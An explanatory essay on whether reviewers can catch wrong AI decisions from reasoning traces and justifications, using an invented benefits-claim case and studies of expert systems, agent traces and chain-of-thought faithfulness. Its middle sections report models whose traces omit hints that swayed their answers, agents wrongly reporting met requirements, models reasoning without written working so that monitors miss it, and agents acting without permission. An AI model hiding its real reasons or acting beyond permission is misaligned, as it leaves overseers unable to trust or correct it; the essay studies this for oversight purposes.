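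2. Find the step that fixed the outcome. This is the step where a different result would have changed the decision and where a different result was a real possibility. Comparing 1,450 with 1,300 could only come out one way. The search that attached this payroll record to this claim could easily have gone differently.
3. Look for missing steps. List the checks a careful caseworker would have made, and see which ones have no entry. Here, nothing compares identity numbers and nobody contacts the claimant.
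4. Open the source. Compare the identity number on the payroll record with the one on the claim.

A caseworker with only two minutes should find the search and open the record it returned.

Missing steps are the hardest to spot because a trace normally lists only what happened. TEIRESIAS had a partial solution. In one example from *Explanation*, MYCIN wrongly lists the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as a possible cause of an infection, and an expert uses the trace to find out why. The rule responsible had fired partly because MYCIN did not know the organism's category. When the expert asks HOW this came about, TEIRESIAS lists two rules that could have supplied the category but failed. One required the patient to have caught the infection in hospital. The other had several conditions, including meningitis and an age of about two months or less. The patient was a 34-year-old man with a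 blood infection from outside hospital, so both rules were right to fail. The expert concludes that the system lacks a rule it should have had. (The developers had deleted one to create the example.)

TEIRESIAS listed failed rules only during debugging, on the grounds that they would not normally help an average observer. A reviewer, unlike an average observer, probably needs them. An entry such as "identity check: not run" would point the caseworker straight to the error, but the designers have to decide in advance which checks to record when they don't run.

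### Why traces are hard to use

The most obvious problem with traces is their length. In experiments by Vineis and colleagues, a log and the instructions for summarising it could exceed 250,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). That was more than their language model could process at once, and it is more than any caseworker will read for a single claim.

Shortening a trace can remove the step that matters. TEIRESIAS let users skip several steps at a time by typing, for example, WHY 4 instead of WHY. To decide how much each step counted, it used the rule's certainty factor (CF), a number that is 1 when the conclusion is certain:

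information = −log(CF)

A rule with a CF of 1 has no information by this measure, so it adds nothing to the distance and the summary can skip it. This works well for definitions, such as the rule that a rod-shaped, gram-positive organism is a gram-positive rod. But if the benefits system treated a name match as certain, the match would also score zero, and the summary could leave out the step that caused the error.

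Traces also contain steps that have nothing to do with the subject. Southwick notes that most expert systems include rules for book-keeping, efficiency or asking questions in a sensible order, and that these appear in the explanation alongside the real reasoning. MYCIN's first eight or nine questions came from a start-up routine that worked differently from the rest of the system, so a physician who typed WHY at that stage could get perplexing answers. The developers could have tidied up these answers, but they ranked accuracy above comprehensibility because they also wanted to use the explanations for debugging.

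Finally, as with the tetracycline rule, a trace doesn't explain why a step is valid. Typing WHY did not help because, as Clancey explains, MYCIN translated it into a question about which rule used a fact and what conclusion that rule was being used to reach. In the benefits case, the trace would likewise not show that an earnings limit was out of date.

### How well people find errors in agent traces

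Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies on whether people can use traces to catch an agent's mistakes. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that carries out tasks in a web browser while a person supervises. Its trace lists the plan and each action, with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

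In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

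Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, which makes it the closest of the three to an account of the agent's plan. The citation design was a written summary with links to screenshots. The specification design listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants reviewed finished tasks and always had access to the full trace.

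| Design | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants did best with the specification design but took about a third longer. The differences may partly reflect the tasks, because each design was used with a different set of three. Participants who approved a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps looked reasonable or logical. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of actions but not how well the agent carried out each one. But participants also got lost when a display was too loosely connected to the agent's process. They went back to the full trace more often with the specification design than with the other two.

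The interface in the third study combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot, and separate symbols marked requirements as met, contradicted or unknown. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half the answers were wrong.

The table gives the results, with effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations and adjusted for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The paper does not report the number of errors caught, but it can be calculated from the published averages.

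| Measure | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | – |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |
| Confidence when approving a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 |

The new interface helped people find errors faster, but they didn't find more of them. They caught 54% of errors with both displays, and accuracy rose slightly only because there were two fewer false alarms.

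The confidence scores are the most worrying result. With the original trace, people were much less confident when they wrongly approved an answer than when they rightly approved one, but this difference disappeared with the new interface. An agency that sends low-confidence approvals to a second caseworker would have caught some errors with the original trace, and probably far fewer with the new interface.

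The ticks may be part of the cause, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. They prepared the displays by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick beside that requirement. They did this deliberately, and it is realistic, since a display that relies on the agent's account will repeat its mistakes. In the benefits case, a mistaken green tick beside "claimant's earnings confirmed" would be worse than no display.

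All of these estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no saving, and the interval for confidence in missed errors only just excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88). Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Few caseworkers would have time to redo the work for every claim.

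### Explanations built from execution logs

A display that relies on the agent's own account of what it did will repeat the agent's errors. Vineis and colleagues tried to avoid this by building a system that ties every statement in an explanation to a specific log entry.

It first splits the user's goal into separate requirements. For each requirement, at each step of the log, it records whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled, whether anything the agent wrote supports it, and whether anything from outside the agent does. A language model proposes these marks, and ordinary code rejects any that don't cite a suitable log entry. If the agent treats a requirement as settled without either kind of evidence, the report labels it "ungrounded". A language model then turns the finished report into a short narrative.

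The system was tested on 548 logs from three question-answering agents. For 32 of the logs, a person filled in the same kind of report by hand, and the system's reports matched these on 82% of the requirements, counted step by step, with any discrepancy making an entry wrong. When the same language model filled in the whole report in one go, it matched on only 6%. This gap probably overstates the system's advantage, because the model was small (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and the standard was so strict that 74% of its one-go reports scored zero.

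Human raters also compared the system's narratives with the original logs. They considered all 32 at least partly faithful, but rejected 46% of the summaries that the model wrote directly from a log. An agency that asks a language model to summarise an agent's log directly should therefore expect many unfaithful summaries, at least from a small model. Having another model check them may not help much, because human raters approved of the overall quality of 22% of the direct summaries, while a language model acting as judge approved of 83%.

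Vineis and colleagues did not test whether these explanations help people catch wrong decisions, and they state that the system does not assess whether the agent's answer is correct. In the benefits case, the system's usefulness would depend on its list of requirements. If the list included "the payroll record belongs to the claimant", the report could label that requirement ungrounded, and the caseworker would know to check it. But the system generates the list from the user's goal, and a goal such as "find claimants who earn over the limit" might not produce that requirement.

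The labels have a weakness too. If the agent had written "this is the claimant's record", the system could count that sentence as internal evidence and label the requirement "self grounded". Vineis and colleagues class this label as agreement between behaviour and evidence. A caseworker should read it as a warning, because the only support for the claim is the agent's own statement.

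## Testing whether the stated reasoning produced the decision

If an agent writes "this is the claimant's record", a caseworker can check the statement by opening the record. It is much harder to check whether the statement influenced the agent's decision. Software writes a log entry because an event has happened, but a language model generates its reasoning trace word by word, as it does its answer, and nothing in that process ensures that the trace includes everything that affected the answer.

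Suppose the benefits system is a language model, and an earlier caseworker has typed "this one looks wrong to me" in the notes on the claimant's file. The note makes the model more likely to propose stopping the payment, but the model's trace mentions only the payroll record and the earnings limit. Even if every sentence in the trace is accurate, the reviewer would not learn from it that the note had changed the decision.

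Many reviewers don't see the raw trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access: the model's internal computation, the raw trace, a processed version such as the developer's summary, and the explanation in the user's interface. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortions. A summary might leave out signs of uncertainty or a change of conclusion, which a reviewer would most want to see. Li and colleagues did not test summaries, but Vineis and colleagues found that direct summaries of agents' logs were often unfaithful.

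### Explanations built apart from the reasoning

Around 1990, Michael Wick and William Thompson deliberately separated explanation from reasoning in expert systems, in work that Lacave and Diez describe. They called the result "reconstructive" explanation. Their explainer took some clues from the expert system's reasoning but otherwise used its own knowledge of the subject to build a new argument for the system's conclusion.

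The designers of a reconstructive system at least knew what passed from the reasoning to the explanation, because they had built the connection, but nobody knows this about a language model's trace. The trace may be the reasoning that produced the answer, an argument for an answer the model had already reached, or a mixture of the two, and a reader can't tell which from the wording.

### Changing one factor in the input

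The usual test is to change something in the input and see whether the answer changes without the trace mentioning why. The benefits agency could run it like this:

1. Take 100 claims for which the model proposes to continue the payment.
2. Add one sentence to each file, such as "A senior caseworker thinks this payment should stop", and change nothing else.
3. Run the model again and pick out the claims where it now proposes to stop the payment.
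4. Read the traces for those claims and count how many mention the added sentence.

Researchers call the added sentence a hint. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, give an exact definition of an answer that a hint has moved. If y₀ is the answer without the hint and y₁ is the answer with it, the model relied on the hint when

y₁ ≠ y₀ and y₁ = the hinted answer.

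Both conditions are necessary because a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it without the hint, and a model that switches to a third answer has not followed the hint.

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A, and the models picked up the pattern without mentioning it. According to Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Turpin and colleagues concluded that such explanations are systematically unfaithful. Chen and colleagues ran similar tests in 2025 on models trained to reason at length, and reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues still thought reasoning traces were useful for spotting bad behaviour, though not sufficient alone.

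The same problem appears without a planted hint. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and separately whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. An agency could similarly ask a model in one session whether a claimant qualifies and in another whether the claimant should be disqualified.

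### What a disclosure rate leaves out

Suppose that 40 of the agency's 100 claims switch to "stop" and that the traces for 10 of those 40 mention the senior caseworker. The disclosure rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. This doesn't show that three-quarters of the model's reasoning is false.

The 30 traces that omit the senior caseworker's opinion may still contain real reasoning. The opinion might have prompted the model to re-examine the earnings, and the trace might describe that second look accurately. Such a trace would be incomplete but not invented. The 10 traces that mention the opinion don't prove much either, since a trace could dismiss the opinion even though it had changed the answer.

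The rate also covers only the sentence the agency chose to add. It gives no information about the 60 claims that didn't switch, or about influences nobody has tested, such as the claimant's postcode. It doesn't measure how many decisions are wrong either, because a senior caseworker's opinion might push the model towards the right answer.

A language model can also give different answers to the same file by chance, which the agency can check by rerunning the original files unchanged. If 5 of the 100 answers switch anyway, the added sentence probably changed only about 35 answers, and the rate becomes 10 ÷ 35, or 29%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 14% to 40% for 10 out of 40.

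Finally, a published disclosure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers decided what counted as a mention. Richard Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 traces, all from cases where a hint had influenced the answer. One method searched for set phrases, another combined this search with a language model, and the third relied on a language model's judgement. Changing the method could reverse which of two models looked more faithful. When Zaman and Srivastava checked the language model they had used to identify mentions, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it had found only 31% of the real ones.

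### Altering or cutting the reasoning

Other tests change the trace instead of the file. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut traces short or put mistakes into them, then had the model continue from there to an answer. If the answer stays the same whatever the trace contains, the trace probably didn't produce it.

In the benefits case, the agency could change "1,450" to "1,250" in the model's trace and let the model continue from there. If it now proposes to continue the payment, the written figure influenced the decision. If it still proposes to stop the payment, the result is ambiguous. The model may not have used the written figure, or it may have corrected the figure from the payroll record, as a careful caseworker would.

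Zaman and Srivastava compared this approach with the hint test. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint, which was a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, or black squares next to the hinted option. By their count, at least 80% of the traces for answers that changed with the hint did not mention it. They then ran two more tests on these supposedly unfaithful traces.

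The filler test replaced the whole trace with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. The unlearning test retrained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and counted the trace as faithful if forgetting any step changed the answer. For one model, at least half of the traces passed for every task and hint. This is a weak standard, since one influential step is enough to pass, but it shows that a trace can omit the hint and still contain reasoning that affects the answer.

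Zaman and Srivastava also ran each question 128 times. With the professor's opinion as the hint, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 runs for nearly 90% of questions. They take this as a sign that the single traces were incomplete, not unfaithful. That reading is generous, because a model that mentions a hint in only one run in ten will mention it at least once in 16 runs about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). They reply that if mentions were just luck, mentions of the other two hints should have increased similarly with more runs, and in the small models they barely did. This is a fair point about the professor's opinion, but it also suggests that rerunning the model won't reveal every kind of influence, and a caseworker normally sees only one run.

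Their most useful experiment splits a hint's influence into two parts. The direct effect is what happens when the model gets the hint but has to use the trace it wrote without it. The indirect effect is what happens when the model doesn't get the hint but has to use the trace it wrote after seeing it. Here are some invented figures for the benefits case:

| File | Trace | Chance of "stop" |
|---|---|---|
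| Original | Written from the original file | 20% |
| With the senior caseworker's opinion | Written from the original file | 50% |
| Original | Written after reading the opinion | 45% |

The direct effect is 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25. The file in the last row doesn't contain the opinion, so the extra 25 points must have come through the trace, even if the senior caseworker doesn't appear in it.

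In the real experiment, the professor's opinion had an indirect effect above zero for all three small models on every task, although the direct effect was sometimes larger. So something can influence a decision through a trace that never mentions it. In casework, the trace might contain an unusually harsh reading of the evidence with no sign of what prompted it.

### Testing the tests

To check whether a faithfulness test works, researchers need traces already known to be faithful or unfaithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares automatic scores, including one based on removing reasoning steps, with human labels for individual traces. The scores failed to detect unfaithful traces on questions that the models had answered wrongly. This is a serious problem for reviewers, whose job is to find wrong decisions.

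Human labels are an imperfect standard because the people who assign them can't see the model's computation either. Researchers can instead edit a model so that they know which of two explanations is faithful, then check whether a test identifies it. Zaman and Srivastava built a benchmark this way. The filler test did best overall, but results varied between tasks and models.

Judging a model is also different from judging one trace. According to *FaithCoT-Bench*, a collection of cases for testing detectors, earlier studies showed that traces can be unfaithful but left open how to decide whether a particular one is. An agency that knows its model discloses a certain kind of influence 25% of the time when it is present still can't tell a caseworker which of today's traces to distrust.

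### Four properties that can come apart

Even a reliable faithfulness test would not show whether reviewers can use a trace to catch problems. Li and colleagues distinguish four properties that people often confuse. They use "monitor" to mean a person or another model that reads the model's output to detect a problem.

| Property | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can the monitor see the reasoning? | Access to the trace |
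| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the internal computation? | Signs of the stated reasoning inside the model, and proof that they affect the output |
| Mechanistic localizability | Can researchers trace the behaviour to a small part of the model? | Changing that part changes the behaviour predictably |
| Behavioural monitorability | Can this monitor detect this problem? | Better accuracy than a simple baseline on new cases |

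The researchers' first case study gives some evidence that the model's stated reasoning was faithful, but the monitor fails. The model, DeepSeek-14B, examined 200 pieces of code for security flaws. Suppressing an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random signals changed it in between 5 and 11. This is modest evidence (p = 0.051) that the stated step influenced the answer.

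A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, yet only 42% of its grades matched the human ones. Grading every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. The researchers repeated the test with two larger models, and across all three tests the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

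In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside text would make a program write past the end of its memory buffer. The claim was wrong, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. The jury unanimously accepted the claim. Two people with the same material agreed moderately well (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), while the jury's agreement with either person was about 0.15.

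In the second case study, a monitor succeeds although nobody knows whether the traces are faithful. The researchers took 398 factual questions and added to each a statement that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. DeepSeek-14B gave that wrong answer on 112 of them. On one history question, it first answered correctly that Pope Urban II was talking about pilgrimages, but switched to trade routes when the prompt said a Stanford professor preferred that answer.

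The traces added nothing to the monitor's accuracy. The monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases into answers the expert had changed and answers the expert had not, but it had been given the correct answers, and a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. Seven attempts to locate the expert's influence in a specific part of the model all failed. Of the traces, 73% mentioned the expert, though this doesn't show that they described the influence accurately.

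The two studies contrast less clearly than the argument suggests. The first provides only thin evidence of faithfulness, and the second does not establish whether faithfulness was present or absent. Li and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Their narrower conclusion, that anyone who claims one of these properties needs evidence for that property, holds up.

They propose that every such claim come with a "licensing statement", in which researchers name the property, describe the kind of trace they examined, and mark each link from model to trace to answer to monitor as supported, unsupported or assumed. If the benefits agency had run only the hint test above, it could report how often the model mentioned a senior caseworker's opinion. It could not present traces to claimants as accounts of how the model decided. It also could not say that caseworkers can spot the affected benefit claims,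 because it would not have tested any caseworkers.

### Problems solved without written reasoning

A trace is most likely to contain the model's real reasoning when the model can't solve the problem without writing out the steps. Fewer problems now meet this condition. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests new models before release.

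One of these properties is a model's need to write out its working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, gives an example from mathematics. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute tested earlier was about six minutes.

Developers report the same trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason without a trace and how well they can control what a trace contains. Models that predict text better after initial training also reason better without a trace, and some later training can give them more control over their traces. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies but expects traces to become harder to monitor as models improve. Google DeepMind has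 called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its traces remain legible (Davies and Bearman, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026).

A model that can reach an answer without written reasoning may still use the reasoning it writes. But most casework is far easier than competition mathematics, so a current model could easily write its reasoning to fit an answer it already had.

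### Why an imperfect trace is still worth reading

Traces are still useful, and few of their critics say otherwise. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, object to treating a trace as a sufficient explanation without further checks, but they recommend keeping traces for what they communicate. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that monitoring traces misses some misbehaviour. They point out that every other known oversight method does too, and argue for using trace monitoring alongside those methods.

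There is good evidence that traces help monitors. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that monitors that could read the trace outperformed those that saw only the model's actions, and that longer traces were usually easier to monitor. Davies and Bearman also cite an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, which they consider arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without permission. OpenAI has said that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Because OpenAI was judging its own tool after the event, its claim deserves less weight than the experiments.

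How much a trace helps depends on the task. Ferreira and colleagues trained small models to follow hints, then tried to identify when the models had done so. On mathematics problems, the written working often led to a different number from the model's answer, and a monitor could detect the mismatch. Traces helped less on common-sense questions, where several lines of reasoning can support the same answer.

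Casework includes both kinds of question. A caseworker can see that something has gone wrong if a trace calculates a claimant's wages as 1,250, which is under the limit, and the model then treats them as over it. But when the question is whether the claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, the model can write a sensible argument for either answer. These experiments also mostly used programs as monitors, and people may respond differently to a fluent trace.

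### What a reviewer may infer from a trace

Suppose the trace in the benefits case includes the sentence "only one record has this name, so I will assume it is the claimant's". The caseworker can then check whether the record is the claimant's, whether or not the sentence played any part in the model's decision. But the sentence alone is not enough to reject the proposal, since the record might be the claimant's.

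A trace without a visible fault is much weaker evidence than a trace with one. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and a fault is visible in the traces of 40% of the wrong proposals and 10% of the right ones. A visible fault then raises the chance that a proposal is wrong from 5% to about 17%, while the absence of one lowers it only to about 3%.

| | Wrong proposals | Right proposals | Share that are wrong |
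|---|---|---|---|
| Trace shows a fault | 20 | 95 | 17% |
| Trace shows no fault | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |

A visible fault in the trace raises the chance that a proposal is wrong from 5% to 17%, so the 115 claims with faulty traces deserve a closer look first. A clean trace lowers the chance only to 3.4%. If the caseworkers approved all 885 claims with clean traces without checking the records, they would let through 30 of the 50 wrong proposals.

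## Checking the justification of a decision

A caseworker can ask whether there are good reasons to stop a claimant's payment, regardless of what led the system to propose stopping it. A justification presents those reasons as an argument, which the caseworker can check part by part.

### The parts of an argument

The best-known way to divide an argument into parts comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 book *The Uses of Argument*. According to *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009), Toulmin wanted to show that most real arguments do not work like logical proofs. He thought an argument had six kinds of parts, rather than just the premises and conclusion that logicians use.

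Toulmin's example is the claim that a man called Harry is a British subject. The datum, or supporting fact, is that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant, the general rule that connects this fact to the claim, is that people born in Bermuda will generally be British subjects. Because the rule holds only generally, the claim needs a qualifier, such as "presumably". The backing is the reason to accept the warrant, here the nationality laws. A rebuttal is a circumstance that would set the warrant aside, such as Harry's parents being foreigners.

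The benefits case has the same parts. The exception in the last row is invented, like the rest of the case.

| Part | Question it answers | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What should happen? | The payment should stop |
| Datum | What fact supports that? | The claimant earns 1,450 a month |
| Warrant | Why does that fact matter? | People who earn more than 1,300 a month generally don't qualify |
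| Backing | Why accept the rule? | A regulation sets the limit |
| Qualifier | How firm is the conclusion? | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | What would set the rule aside? | The claimant is in the first three months of a new job |

The system's justification contained the claim, the datum and the warrant. It referred vaguely to "the scheme's rules" as backing, and it left out the qualifier and the exception. But the error was in the datum, that the claimant earns 1,450 a month. The justification presented this as a fact, although it is the conclusion of an earlier argument, which the justification left out. A payroll record under the claimant's name shows that amount, and a record under someone's name generally belongs to that person, so the claimant presumably earns it. The obvious rebuttal is that two people can have the same name.

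Warrants, the rules that link facts to a conclusion, need different kinds of backing. Toulmin compares the rules that someone born in Bermuda will be a British subject, that a whale will be a mammal and that a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. The first rests on law, the second on a system of classification and the third on statistics. A caseworker can check an earnings limit by reading the regulation, but a loan officer needs repayment data to check whether people with irregular incomes often default.

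### How XPLAIN recorded its reasons

A system can report the backing for a rule only if it has a record of that backing, and expert systems usually didn't. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares them to a cook who bakes a good cake by following a recipe but can't explain what the baking powder is for.

Swartout was working on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in large amounts. In 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to try the program and say aloud any questions they had. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to explain that the patient was due to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program could describe its own steps, but it had no record of the medical reasons for them. For example, it could report that it set a "factor of reduction"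 to 0.75 if a patient's blood calcium was above 10, but not why calcium mattered.

His solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advisor's code itself and recorded its reasons as it went. XPLAIN started with two bodies of knowledge. The domain model contained medical facts, such as that high calcium can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous heart rhythm. The domain principles were general methods for treating patients. Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, gives an example of a principle with three parts:

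- **Goal:** anticipate toxicity.
- **Domain rationale:** look for a finding that can cause the same dangerous change as too much of the drug.
- **Prototype method:** if the patient has that finding, give less of the drug.

XPLAIN broke the goal of administering digitalis down into smaller goals. When it reached the goal of anticipating toxicity, it searched the domain model for findings that fitted the rationale. High calcium and low potassium both fitted, because each can cause ventricular fibrillation, as can too much digitalis. XPLAIN then wrote code to reduce the dose in each case, and recorded the principle and facts that the code was based on. If a doctor asked about the reduction, XPLAIN could look up that step in the record and give the medical reason for it. Southwick notes that XPLAIN's designers could label steps by the type of user who needed to see them, so it could also leave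 out steps that would interest only a programmer.

An agency could build its benefits system in a similar way. The domain model would contain the earnings limit and the regulation that sets it, and one principle would be to stop a payment when the claimant no longer meets a condition. If the limit rose to 1,500, the agency would update the model and regenerate the program, so the decisions and the justifications would change together. This is safer than storing a standard explanation, since a programmer could update the code and forget to update the explanation.

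XPLAIN's justifications were also faithful, because they came from the record of how it had written the program. But they covered only the general rule. They could show why high calcium calls for a lower dose, but not whether a particular patient's calcium was high. In the benefits case, they would have given an excellent reason for the earnings limit but would not have revealed the mix-up over names.

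### A procedure for checking a justification

A caseworker can check a justification in five steps:

1. **Open each cited fact at its source.** The payroll record should exist and should show 1,450.
2. **Confirm that the fact concerns this case.** The record should be for the right person and the right period. Here, the identity numbers don't match.
3. **Read the rule.** The caseworker needs the version in force on the date of the decision, and should check how it defines "earnings". A limit on average earnings is different from a limit on earnings in any one month.
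4. **Look for an exception.** Exceptions are often in a different part of the regulation from the rule itself. The caseworker then has to check whether any of them applies to the claimant.
5. **Ask what would defeat the argument.** One way to do this is to suppose that the decision later turns out to be wrong, and think of the most likely reason. Then check that.

The first two steps are easy to confuse. In the benefits case, the source contains the figure that the system cited, so a caseworker who stopped after the first step would approve the mistake with more confidence than before.

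The evidence has to be about the right period as well as the right person. In another of Toulmin's examples, all of Jack's sisters had red hair when somebody checked, so his sister Anne presumably has red hair now, but she may have dyed it since. Similarly, a payroll record from March is weak evidence of what the claimant earns in June.

The last two steps could go on indefinitely, since nobody can rule out everything that might defeat an argument. In Toulmin's example, Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British, while the fact that his parents were not foreigners only removes one possible objection. This distinction suggests that the caseworker has to establish the earnings and the limit in every case, but can stop looking for objections after ruling out the likely ones.

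### A good argument from an unreliable source

The main advantage of a justification is that it doesn't have to be faithful, just as the highlighted route through Fok and Weld's maze doesn't. Even if the language model proposed stopping the payment because of an earlier caseworker's note, and produced the argument about earnings only afterwards, the payment should still stop if that argument passes all five checks.

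By an explanation of an answer, most people also mean a justification. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan et al., 2025) defines an explanation as the supporting details that show why an answer is correct, and makes no assumption about why the model gave it. So a model that can't reliably report its own reasoning may still write a justification worth checking.

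The weakness is that a logically valid argument can start from a false fact, as it does in the benefits case, or from a true fact that was selectively chosen. Suppose the rule uses average earnings over a year, and a claimant who normally earns 1,100 a month has a one in twenty chance of going over 1,300 in any month because of extra shifts. The chance of at least one such month in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A system that cited only the highest month could make a plausible case against nearly half of such claimants using only genuine payroll records.

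The caseworker wouldn't find this error by opening the cited record, because the record is accurate and belongs to the claimant. They would have to notice that the rule uses an average, then look up the eleven months the system didn't cite.

### Whether people check the sources

A justification can link to its sources, but the links help only if people use them. Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 people, who each answered eight difficult two-option questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta.

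| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. This fits Ye and Johnson's earlier finding that justifications were especially effective at getting auditors to accept a system's conclusions. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a reviewer needs. But adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

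Even with sources alone, people accepted more than two-thirds of Theta's wrong answers. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked a link, compared with 24% if they had links but didn't click. Some of this difference may be because more careful people click more. The links also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong (5.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.92 with neither sources nor an explanation), so links can do harm when people don't open them.

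These percentages are probably worse than an agency would see, because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. The links also led to whole web pages, so people who clicked still had to find the relevant passage.

Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. One included both the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three explanations were inconsistent, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions. Still, most people missed or ignored contradictions they could have found without opening a source. A caseworker should first check the justification for contradictions, since this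 takes only a few seconds.

### Passages compared with a model's explanation

If people rarely click links, the obvious remedy is to show the relevant passage on the screen. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 162 members of the public to check facts, such as where a study took place, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the extracted fact, and the third saw a language model's explanation of it.

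The last two columns of the table are estimates calculated from the published averages. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that people rejected, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers they rejected.

| Support | Time per answer | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | about 81% | about 16% |
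| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | about 40% | about 2% |

The passages look like a good compromise. People who used them were faster than people with the full article and about as accurate.

People who read the model's explanation were faster still, and they were not significantly less accurate than the other groups. But they accepted 86.5% of the answers, when only about 70% were right, and missed more than half of the errors. They were also just as confident as the other groups. This problem is hard to see in overall accuracy, and would be harder to see if errors were rarer. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, this group would have had the highest accuracy of the three, at about 95%, while still missing most of the errors.

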